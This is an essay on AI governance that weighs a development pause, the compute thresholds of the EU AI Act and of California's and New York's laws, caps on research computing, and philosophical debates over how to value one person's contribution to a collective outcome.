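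Amodei is interested in slowing down but opposes a full pause for three reasons. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The first is a strong argument against an American pause that outlasts the American lead, but a weak one against a two-month pause. The second counts against any delay, but a six-month pause would postpone only a twentieth as much medical progress as a ten-year halt, so the losses from the longer halt are no argument against the shorter pause. The third is an argument that the risk is low to begin with. If the risk starts at 5 per cent instead of 40 and halves every five years, the first year of a pause removes only 0.6 points. If the pause also does harm equal to 2 points a year, even a short one does more harm than good.

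## What does a compute threshold change?

A waiting period slows a company down whichever model it has just finished. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York instead place duties on companies that make models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. This measure is convenient because developers plan their computing in advance, so they know before training begins whether a model will cross the threshold, whereas they can't test what it can do until it exists.

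### The thresholds in law

The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Under the AI Act (current wording in the European Commission's *Article 51*), regulators presume that a model above the threshold is among the most capable and therefore carries "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

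The EU allows exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most capable, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also put a model from below the threshold into the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

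California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set the compute threshold ten times higher and add a test of company size.

| Law | Line | Who has the full duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Providers of all models above the line, unless the Commission agrees to an exception | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers above the line with annual revenue over $500 million | In force |
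| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the two American states, a smaller company that crosses the compute threshold has to publish basic facts about its models and report critical safety incidents. Only larger companies must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's first version applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definitions.

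Both state laws also contain a baseline like the one companies use to calculate marginal risk. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in much the same form in a public source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same dangerous instructions, but not a competitor's chatbot.

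### Modified models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that further trains another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the cut-off is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The new provider has to document only its own changes, but if the original model carried systemic risk, it must also assess and reduce that risk.

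The Commission made the rule relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation. A fixed cut-off would have caught small changes to big models and missed big changes to small ones. Few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, but the Commission expects the rule to matter more later.

The rule judges each modification separately, so it has the same weakness as a limit on each release's marginal risk. If three companies in turn add 30 per cent of the original computation, the final model has been trained with nearly twice the original computation, but no company has added more than a third. Computation is also a poor guide to a modification's effects, since a company might need very little to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the one-third rule is only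 an indicative criterion and the guidelines aren't binding law.

### Moving the line

If the EU raised its compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, only the models between those two values would drop out, so the case for keeping the lower threshold depends on whether those models need oversight. Models above 10²⁵ may be dangerous enough on average to need oversight, but largely because of the most powerful ones, which either threshold would cover.

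In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models there would be. They expected the world's total computing for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training released models. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest used roughly 90 per cent of training compute. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

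| End of year | All models above 10²⁵ | All models above 10²⁶ | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method for 2020 to 2023, their ranges contained every observed count. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The forecasts may be too low because their database includes only notable models. They may also be higher than the number of models the EU has to supervise, since some models are never sold there and others came out before the duties began.

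On the median forecast, raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ now would exempt about 53 models and leave 24 covered. Suppose that the duties prevent 5 units of harm for each of the 24 and half a unit for each of the 53, and that applying them costs the equivalent of 1 unit per model. The EU should then raise the threshold, because applying the duties to each of the 53 costs twice as much as the harm it prevents. The average benefit over all 77 models is 1.9 units, which seems to justify the lower threshold only because it includes the 24 models that would be covered either way.

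The average can also mislead in the other direction. California's legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so a legal duty may change less at those companies than the danger of their models suggests. If the duties prevent only 2 units of harm for each of the 24 largest models, the average over all 77 falls to 0.97, just below the cost. A legislator who relied on the average would abolish the threshold, although supervising the 24 still prevents harm worth twice the cost.

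Covering another model also leaves a regulator less time for the rest. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Divided equally, that is one and a half people per model for 24 models, but less than half a person per model for 77. A regulator could avoid this by checking the smaller models only briefly. Kumar and Manning suggest three possible responses to the growing number of models: lighter duties for less risky models, more staff, or a narrower scope.

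A threshold set relative to the largest model would keep the workload steady. In the median forecast, the number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest stays at 14 to 16 a year. Whether a relative threshold is an improvement depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute capabilities or from its lead over others. A model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer after a rival trains one twenty times as large.

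The Act leaves this somewhat unclear. It defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026.

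### Just below the line

A compute threshold mostly changes the behaviour of companies that plan to train models close to it. A company that intended to use 10²⁷ FLOP is unlikely to give up 99 per cent of its training to escape the EU's duties, but one that intended to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ could escape them by training about 9 per cent less. That extra training is worth little to the company, while crossing the 10²⁵ threshold triggers all the duties for the most capable models at once. If the duties cost more than the extra training is worth, the company will do better by staying below the threshold.

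The lack of clustering in Ito's electricity data is weak evidence about how companies will respond to a compute threshold. A household that passed a price step paid more only for the units above it, while a company that passes 10²⁵ FLOP takes on duties for the whole model. French labour law is a closer parallel, because many rules start to apply at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), found a sharp drop in the number of firms at that size.

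Training runs just below 10²⁵ would be hard to identify. The Commission lets providers report estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, so a company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ may have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. Outsiders have less information and probably make larger errors, which would blur a cluster of models below the line. They could look for a cluster by comparing the number of models on each side of 10²⁵ with the number on each side of an arbitrary amount, such as 3 × 10²⁵. Even then, a shortage above the line might mean that companies never wanted larger models. Companies' training plans from before and after the law would be better evidence of its effect.

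Developers can also use the counting rules to stay below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains a small model by distilling a larger one needn't count the computation that produced the larger one. A student model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore stay below the threshold even if its teacher took 5 × 10²⁵. Developers can also leave out the computation used to generate artificial training data if the data are public. If they keep the data private, they have to count that computation, including what they used to generate examples they threw away.

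Two features of the EU's rules weaken the incentive to stop just below the threshold. Compute is counted cumulatively, so a provider that releases a model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ can add only one per cent more training before it crosses the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so staying under it doesn't guarantee that a model is exempt. A legislator could weaken the incentive further by phasing in the duties as compute rises, for instance requiring notification at 10²⁵, tests at 3 × 10²⁵ and the strictest security at 10²⁶. Companies would still have a reason to stop below each step, but a weaker one than under a single threshold, because fewer duties would begin there.

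### What ten times the computation buys

To know what changes between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a legislator needs to know how much better the additional training makes a model. Developers often track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. For a given method of training, loss falls roughly as a small power of the computation C. With an exponent of 0.05,

loss is proportional to C^−0.05

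so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies loss by 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Loss, if it is 1 at 10²³ | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.00 | – |
| 10²⁴ | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.71 | 0.09 |

If we divide the improvement from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP into ten equal parts, the average part takes 10²⁵ FLOP, but the first takes only about 8 × 10²² and the last takes 5.5 × 10²⁵, more than half of all the computation. An eleventh equal part would take 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 times the average. A company that budgeted for that part by dividing past computation by past progress would run out of money long before completing it.

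The same curve gives some support to the Commission's one-third rule. If the modifier trains the model in the same general way, an extra third of the original computation cuts loss by about 1.4 per cent, whatever the model's size. A fixed amount of extra computation would change a small model much more than a large one.

A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in usefulness, so models trained with 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations may differ in ways that matter even though their losses are close. Some of the loss comes from text that no model could predict, such as an arbitrary name. Suppose that a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.6 is unavoidable, and that ten times the computation lowers the total by 11 per cent, to 1.78. The avoidable part then falls by more than half, from 0.4 to 0.18. If errors in practical work fall in the same proportion, an error rate of 2 per cent per step drops to 0.9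 per cent, and the chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake rises from 13 to 40 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and errors needn't follow loss so closely, but the example shows why a legislator shouldn't judge the danger of additional training from loss alone. A model that completes a task 13 per cent of the time may be of little use to a criminal, while one that completes it 40 per cent of the time may make the task worth attempting.

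The curve also assumes that methods stay the same. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Kumar and Manning cite growth in training computation of four to five times a year. If growth of 4.5 times a year had produced all of the earlier decline, a decline seven times as fast would take growth of about 37,000 times a year on the same curve. Growth that fast isn't plausible, so better methods must account for most of the acceleration.

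Better training methods weaken any fixed threshold, because new models trained just below it can be more dangerous each year. If these methods cut the computation needed for a given loss to a third each year, then after three years a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. A regulator who wants to cover a fixed level of capability has to keep lowering the threshold. But lowering it would cover even more models, and the main argument for raising it is that the number covered is already growing. The Commission can't serve both aims with one number, and would have to decide whether the threshold is meant to find dangerous models or the most advanced ones.

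### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds of the time were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Methods have improved a lot since then, which supports her claim that the relationship changes quickly.

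Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year for a more limited purpose. As Kumar and Manning summarise the argument, a threshold is a good initial filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. Compute correlates with capability, and regulators can measure it more easily than other inputs, such as data quality or researchers' ideas.

The two positions are largely compatible. Hooker's criticism would be decisive against a law that treated every model above the line as dangerous and every model below it as safe, but a filter only has to select a group with a much higher share of dangerous models than a random sample. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a threshold selects 50 models that include 9 of the 10. Inspectors would find one dangerous model for every five or six they examine, compared with one for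 every 100 if they examined all 1,000.

But the threshold's good average doesn't justify lowering it. If a lower threshold adds 100 models and the tenth dangerous one is among them, finding it takes 100 inspections. That could still be worth doing if one missed model might cause a catastrophe, but the decision should depend on how many inspections it takes to find the tenth model. The first nine took few because their size made them stand out.

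Reasoning models have made the filter less reliable because they work through a problem at length before they answer, which uses a lot of computation after training as well as during it. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers came to rely on this kind of computation, it could derail regulation based on training thresholds. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might solve a problem that normally takes a larger model if a user pays for 1,000 attempts and keeps the best. Those attempts don't count towards the threshold in any of the three laws.

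The laws cover much of the training that produces reasoning models. California and New York explicitly count reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good attempts, and any other later training. The Commission tells providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions, such as training a separate model to score the attempts. Compute therefore still counts if a developer shifts it from the first stage of training to later ones, but not if the developer shifts it to answering users.

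Regulators can partly make up for this by reviewing the thresholds and by looking at models below them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check this. Those criteria favour computation over measures that may track risk more closely, such as test scores, which are known only after training and can depend on who runs the test.

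### Caps on research computing

A threshold on single models doesn't limit how many a company may train, but a cap on research computing does, because it covers all the computing a company may use to develop better AI, including experiments and small training runs. Lifland considers such caps more promising than Amodei's proposal to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

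Halving a company's research computing would slow its progress by less than half, because a company that has to cut back will drop its least promising experiments first. The computing it gives up therefore contributes less than the average unit. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of computing, halving the computing slows progress by 29 per cent.

| Computing left | Speed of progress | Speed lost since the row above |
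|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | – |
| 75% | 87% | 13 points |
| 50% | 71% | 16 |
| 25% | 50% | 21 |
| 0% | 0% | 50 |

Removing each further quarter of the computing slows progress more than removing the one before, and removing the last quarter slows it as much as removing the first three together. A regulator who cut computing by a tenth as a trial would see progress slow by only about 5 per cent, and might wrongly conclude that a cap could never achieve much.

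The square root assumes an exponent of 0.5, but the true exponent is unknown. Halving computing power slows progress by 19 per cent if the exponent is 0.3, and by 43 per cent if it is 0.8. The exponent may also rise as AI agents take over research. If agents can propose far more experiments than a company can run, computing power becomes the scarce input, and halving it slows progress more.

The result also depends heavily on what would have happened without the cap. If a company's research computing would otherwise grow about fourfold a year, as Kumar and Manning expect for AI computing as a whole, then freezing it at today's level has no effect at first. A year later, the company has about a quarter of the computing it would have had and works at about half the speed. The table compares this with a single cut of one half, after which growth continues as before. Both columns assume that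 speed scales with the square root of computing and that computing would otherwise grow 4.1 times a year.

| When a given level of AI would arrive without a cap | Delay if computing halves once | Delay if computing stays at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 3 months | 5 months |
| In 2 years | 5 months | 2 years and 5 months |

The freeze causes a longer delay than the single cut in both rows, even though the cut looks harsher on the day it begins. A company's growth would soon make up for the cut, while the gap from the freeze keeps widening.

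In this simple model, a freeze would gain the year that Larsen and Dean hope for if dangerous capabilities were otherwise 17 months away. The 60-day waiting period would gain about four months in the AI Futures Project's model, so on these figures a freeze could gain considerably more time. But the comparison is rough because the square-root calculation, unlike the project's model, leaves out the speed-up from AI doing the research. The calculation also assumes that the freeze begins at once and everybody obeys it.

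The unit of the cap matters too. In one of the forecasts that Kumar and Manning rely on, the efficiency of AI chips improves 1.65-fold a year. If a regulator froze the number of chips, a company that kept replacing old ones would gain 65 per cent more computing each year, and its research would still speed up by 28 per cent a year. A cap in FLOP would prevent that, but inspectors would then have to measure how much computing each chip does as well as count the chips. They would also have to distinguish research from serving customers, because the same chips can switch from one to the other within an hour.

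## When do estimates made one person at a time mislead a group?

A government can cap research computing only if enough legislators vote for the cap, and many of them will only if enough of the public wants it. Almost any one supporter could do nothing without changing the result, yet the supporters together decide it. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to value a single contribution of this kind, usually using the example of buying a chicken.

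### A small chance of a large effect

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a problem for people who judge acts by their results. If farms raise just as many chickens when one shopper stops buying them, that shopper's purchases seem to do no harm, even though a million shoppers' purchases plainly do.

Peter Singer had offered an answer in 1980. Farms must respond to falling demand at some point, even if nobody knows where. If one new vegetarian in 10,000 tips the industry into raising 100,000 fewer birds, each has a one-in-10,000 chance of sparing 100,000, which is worth as much as the certainty of sparing ten. Alastair Norcross made a similar argument in 2004, and Kagan put it in general terms. Suppose that every T-th purchase, more or less, leads a butcher to order another T chickens. A shopper who doesn't know how many people have bought since the last order has a one-in-T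 chance of triggering the next one, so the expected effect is

(1/T) × T = 1 chicken

This is also the average effect of all the purchases. The two agree because the total effect of n acts is the sum of what each adds in turn:

V(n) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n−1)]

If the total effect is zero when nobody acts, the marginal effects of n people add up to their total effect, so the mean marginal effect equals the average effect per person. Someone equally likely to occupy any place in the sequence should therefore expect to add the average, even if all but one of the marginal effects are zero. For example, if the hundredth person to join adds 10 units and the other 99 add nothing, someone equally likely to be any of the 100 should expect to add 0.1 units.

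### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, denies that a purchase that could trigger the production of T more items has a one-in-T chance of doing so. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers, and sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them for heat. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 to customers this month. The one-in-T reasoning would give each customer a one-in-5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more T-shirts to be printed. But a customer who knows Richard's business knows that sales never come near 18,000. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, one purchase adds, on average, about a sixteen-millionth of a T-shirt to production.

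Budolfson thinks meat markets have similar buffers. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and ranchers in a bad year may feed their cattle less before they reduce the herd. He argues that even small buffers, if they reliably exist at every stage of the supply chain, will almost certainly keep one shopper's choice from affecting the farm.

McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, reply that shoppers can't tell from the existence of a buffer how close they are to a threshold. A supermarket that throws meat away may be about to cut its order. Competition also keeps farmers' profits low, so a small fall in demand can push out the farm nearest to closing. They suppose that the smallest change a poultry distributor can make is to delay one farm's birds by a day, which affects about 900 birds. They conclude that a shopper has roughly a one-in-900 chance of preventing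 the production of 900 birds. The figure of 900 birds comes from industry data, but the one-in-900 chance holds only if shoppers are equally likely to be anywhere between two thresholds, which is the point in dispute.

Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, so a purchase is less likely to have an effect, but the effect is larger when it does. On this view, the T-shirt customer's expected effect is tiny because the customer knows so much about Richard's sales and printing rule. Nobody knows anything comparable about the world market for chicken. Hedden allows one exception, which is that if producers deliberately keep their thresholds far from expected demand, as Richard in effect does, even an ignorant customer should expect to be far from a threshold. He doubts that many independent producers could arrange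 this across a whole market.

In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) begin with the effect of a large change. By one economic estimate, if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise only about 760,000 more, because higher prices would put off other buyers. The effects of those million purchases, made one after another, have to add up to 760,000, so they can't all be close to zero. A shopper who is 95 per cent sure that the year's total will fall between 9.58 and 9.62 billion still has no idea which million within that range it will fall in. From these figures, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell calculate that one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken, which is 0.76 minus an allowance for what the shopper does know about the total.

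They also address the worry that signals get lost. If only one order in ten reaches the farm, a single purchase and a million purchases both lose nine tenths of their expected effect. The 760,000 figure already includes any such loss.

The dispute isn't over. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* concludes that attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. But Isaacs and colleagues have the stronger argument when someone has measured a large change and nobody can tell exactly where they fall within it.

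Their reasoning supports a particular average, though. If a person could be anywhere between a and b in the sequence, the expected effect is

[V(b) − V(a)] / (b − a)

which is the average over that range. It equals the overall average, V(n)/n, if the range runs from zero to n, or if returns are constant. Under the doubling rule for safety research, a newcomer who knows only that the field has between 900 and 1,100 people should expect to cut the risk by 0.00145 points, while the average for the first 1,000 researchers is 0.01. Uncertainty about the size of the field is no excuse for dividing its total effect by its headcount.

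Buffers don't always make the individual and collective estimates differ, either. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that the best reasons for one person not to bother often apply equally to the group. If Richard is heading for 15,000 sales, 500 friends who all buy a T-shirt will cause no more printing than one would. The estimates differ when a group is large enough to get through the buffer but a single member is not, which here takes about 3,000 people.

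### A law that needs enough supporters

Suppose a law would do a million units of good and will pass if enough people sign up to support it. If the number required is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20,000, each new supporter has a one-in-20,000 chance of being decisive. Each therefore adds an expected 50 units, whether 1,000 or 15,000 people have already signed up, and the average per supporter is also 50.

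Now suppose the campaigners have talked to legislators and expect the threshold to be near 10,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000. They are about 95 per cent sure it lies between 8,000 and 12,000. The table gives the expected values before the vote.

| Supporters | Chance of passing | Average per supporter | Next supporter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 in 10 million | 0.00006 | 0.0015 |
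| 8,000 | 2.3% | 2.8 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50 | 399 |
| 12,000 | 97.7% | 81 | 54 |
| 15,000 | Almost certain | 67 | 0.0015 |

At 10,000 supporters, the average is 50 units, as before, but the next supporter adds eight times as much. At 15,000, the average is higher, but the next supporter adds almost nothing.

The tiny figures at 5,000 and 15,000 depend on great confidence in the estimated threshold. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the legislators misled the campaigners and the threshold could be anywhere up to 20,000, the 15,001st supporter adds 2.5 units. That is more than 1,600 times the figure in the table, though still only about 4 per cent of the average. People who calculate that their contribution is worth nothing should therefore check how sure they are of the model, because even a small chance that it is wrong can account for most of the contribution's expected value.

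A group's estimate of its effect can be very different from its members' individual estimates. When there are 5,000 supporters, one more person adds 0.0015 units. If another 5,000 people each estimate their own effect this way, their estimates add up to about 7 units. But if they all join, the chance of passing rises to 50 per cent and they add 500,000 units, or 100 each.

The average effect per supporter is the right estimate for a person who has no idea where the threshold lies between zero and the full number of supporters. It is also right for a group choosing between the whole campaign and no campaign. People who can locate the threshold should instead use their chance of being decisive. Hedden notes that voters often can, because polls show roughly how close an election is. A vote is worth much less than the average in a landslide and can be worth more in a close race.

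McMullen and Halteman mention another difference between shoppers and voters. A chicken that nobody buys today stays in stock and may reduce a later order, while a surplus vote does nothing for the next election. Some political work does carry over, however. A supporter who stays on a campaign's mailing list after a proposed law is voted down may help it pass next time, so counting only the present vote would undervalue that supporter.

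### Effects that don't add up

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, an online essay, gives the example of a debate that a panel of three judges decides by two votes to one. Either judge in the majority could have changed the result, so each has a marginal effect of one victory. Those effects add up to two victories, although the debate has only one winner. If all three judges had agreed, none of them could have changed the result alone, so their marginal effects would add up to zero.

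People may respond to sums like these by dividing the result instead. Carter's *Dilemmas*, a column in Philosophy Now, gives the example of two friends who save 100 lives together and take credit for 50 each. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, calls this the share-of-the-total view and counts it as the first of his five mistakes, because people who followed it would let others die.

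He imagines 100 miners trapped by a flood, whom four people can raise to safety by standing on a platform. Three are ready, and you could be the fourth. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. Your share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, so on the share-of-the-total view, you should join the platform. But if you do, the ten other people die, and the miners would have been saved without you.

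In a variation, nobody can replace you, but you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share is still 25, so the view implies that you should go there, saving 50 people and letting 100 die. In both cases you get the right answer by comparing what would happen if you joined with what would happen if you didn't. Your share doesn't reflect the replacement in the first case, or the other three's inability to save anyone without you in the second.

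The second mistake is to think that only the effects of a particular act can make it wrong. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, but together they killed someone. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The owners of the five asbestos mines are in the same position as the two shooters.

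Ben Eggleston argues in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) that Parfit's conclusion makes mere participation matter morally, which is inconsistent with his reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. If joining a harmful group counts against a person even when it changes nothing, it is hard to see why joining the miners' rescue should not count in a person's favor when it also changes nothing. One way to resolve this is to separate assigning blame from choosing what to do. Rescuers deciding where to go need to know what would happen without them, while a court judging the two gunmen has to assign blame.

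The other mistakes are to ignore small chances, which Singer's argument corrects, and to ignore effects because they are trivial or imperceptible. In Parfit's best-known illustration, a thousand torturers each press a button that turns up the current on every victim by a step too small to feel, and together they cause agony. The New Statesman quotes his answer: "we must appeal to what the torturers together do." It also reports a doubt from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who questions whether putting one victim through all thousand steps is no worse than giving a thousand victims one step each.

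Hedden thinks at least one step must increase the pain, even if the victim can't tell. If every step left the victim in exactly as much pain as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first, which is false. A torturer who doesn't know which steps increase the pain is therefore in the same position as the shopper with a one-in-T chance. The same reasoning applies to a series of model releases that each add too little risk for any test to detect.

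### Benefits that come in jumps

Côté and Steuwer call forecasting from past returns "myopic marginalism". Their most serious examples against it are harmful customs that persist because everyone else follows them. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for a thousand years, and the practice ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Before then, a family that stopped alone damaged its daughter's chances of marriage. The first families to stop were therefore worse off, while the family that made the minority large enough brought nearly all the benefit.

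An evaluator who examined such a campaign shortly before the tipping point would find costs and no results. Côté and Steuwer compare this to using an instrument that measures one kind of charity well and barely detects another. A low reading would then reflect the instrument's limits more than the charity's effectiveness.

Donors could reply that they should stick to what they can measure, since many well-meant programmes achieve nothing. Côté and Steuwer cite one count in which up to 75 per cent of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit. They accept that a cautious donor may reasonably prefer bednets, which have good evidence behind them. But if every donor makes the cautious choice every time, all the money goes to health and income, and none to work against oppression. Each donor's choice is reasonable, but together they may produce a pattern of giving that few of them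 would have chosen.

Others reply that effective altruists already back projects with uncertain, all-or-nothing benefits, including much of the work on AI. This describes the movement fairly, though Côté and Steuwer aim their criticism mainly at its work on global poverty. Some also suggest that donors pool their money and ask what the whole pool could achieve. That helps if the pool is large enough to cross the threshold, but Côté and Steuwer answer that donors still don't know where the threshold is.

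They may give up on estimation too early. They write that in such cases we know only that the tipping point lies between one person and everybody, which they consider too little to go on. The argument about chickens begins with about as little information. Suppose a custom involves 10,000 families, ending it is worth a million units, and the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere. The first family that a charity persuades is worth 100 units in expectation. If the charity has persuaded 2,000 families and the custom hasn't ended, the tipping point must be among the other 8,000, so the next family is worth 125 units, though an evaluator who went by past results would value it at zero.

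The estimate of 125 units assumes that the custom will collapse if enough families leave. If the charity had initially thought this only 50% likely, the next family would now be worth about 56 units. These figures are guesses, and a donor who distrusts them could still choose the bednets. But a donor can at least use them to compare the next family with other uses of the money, whereas a past return of zero would never give a donor a reason to start.

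### Dividing the credit

Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value could in principle handle jumps correctly. It credits each contributor with their added effect, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Two people are needed to move the lump of magma, so whoever joins second adds the whole lump. Each person is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets credit for half a lump.

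An example with three people shows how the method handles unequal contributions. Suppose Ana drafts a law on AI testing, Ben knows the legislators and Chloe organises public support. The law has a 12 per cent chance of passing with Ana alone, 36 per cent with Ana and Ben, 24 per cent with Ana and Chloe, and 60 per cent with all three. Without Ana's draft, it has no chance.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
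|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | 36 | 0 | 24 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (mean)** | **34** | **16** | **10** |

The Shapley values add up to 60 percentage points, the whole effect of the team. The marginal effects add up to 120, since the chance would fall by 60 points if Ana left, 36 if Ben left, and 24 if Chloe left. A funder who had promised $1,000 for each point that a person added would pay $60,000 using the Shapley values but $120,000 using the marginal effects, which is $2,000 for each point actually gained.

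This makes the Shapley value useful for sharing out credit or a fixed reward, but it can mislead somebody deciding what to do. Suppose Chloe could leave to work on an equally valuable law and raise its chance of passing by 15 points. Her departure would lower the chance of Ana and Ben's law passing by 24 points, a net loss of 9 points across the two laws. Her Shapley value on the present team is only 10, so comparing it with the 15 points would wrongly favour leaving. The same mistake can occur in the flooded mine, where four rescuers are all necessary to save 100 people and each has a Shapley value of 25 lives, the same as on the share-of-the-total view.

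Hiring can go wrong in the same way. Suppose moving the lump of magma is worth $100 and each worker costs $30. If the farmer hires two workers, she makes a profit of $40. If she hires a third, any two of the three can do the job, so each has a Shapley value of about $33. That is still more than the wage, but the third worker adds no value and the farmer's profit falls to $10. To avoid this, she has to compare the profit from teams of each size, as Côté and Steuwer also recommend.

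Côté and Steuwer doubt that donors will often have enough information to use the method, because it requires an estimate of what every possible team would achieve. Three people can form seven teams, but 20 can form more than a million. Even so, they think that unreliable estimates may sometimes be good enough to show that one programme beats another.

### Advice for one person and for a movement

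Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, complained on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 that people in the movement had lost track of what "marginal" means. The word originally described the best next step for one more person, given what everyone else was already doing. She says people now use it for the best action for anyone at any time, which is nearly the opposite.

One of her examples is the advice to keep quiet about AI safety while working one's way up in government. This may have been plausible advice for the next person to follow six years earlier, although she had doubts even then. The public now knows far more about AI safety, but people still repeat the advice as if it were permanently correct.

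Her complaint about assumed futures matters especially for campaigns. If people assume that no pause will happen, they conclude that campaigning for one would achieve nothing and do something else, which makes their forecast more accurate. One person may have to take public opinion as given, but a movement forecasting it has to account for what its own members will do.

Elmore also thinks people wrongly equate marginal thinking with looking for enormous leverage. She often senses that the slow work of changing public opinion seems trivial to them compared with a slim chance of joining the world's most successful company or making a technical breakthrough. In her view, a marginal calculation can favour adding one person's effort to work that others are already doing. She gives no figures, and whether she is right depends on how close the campaign is to succeeding.

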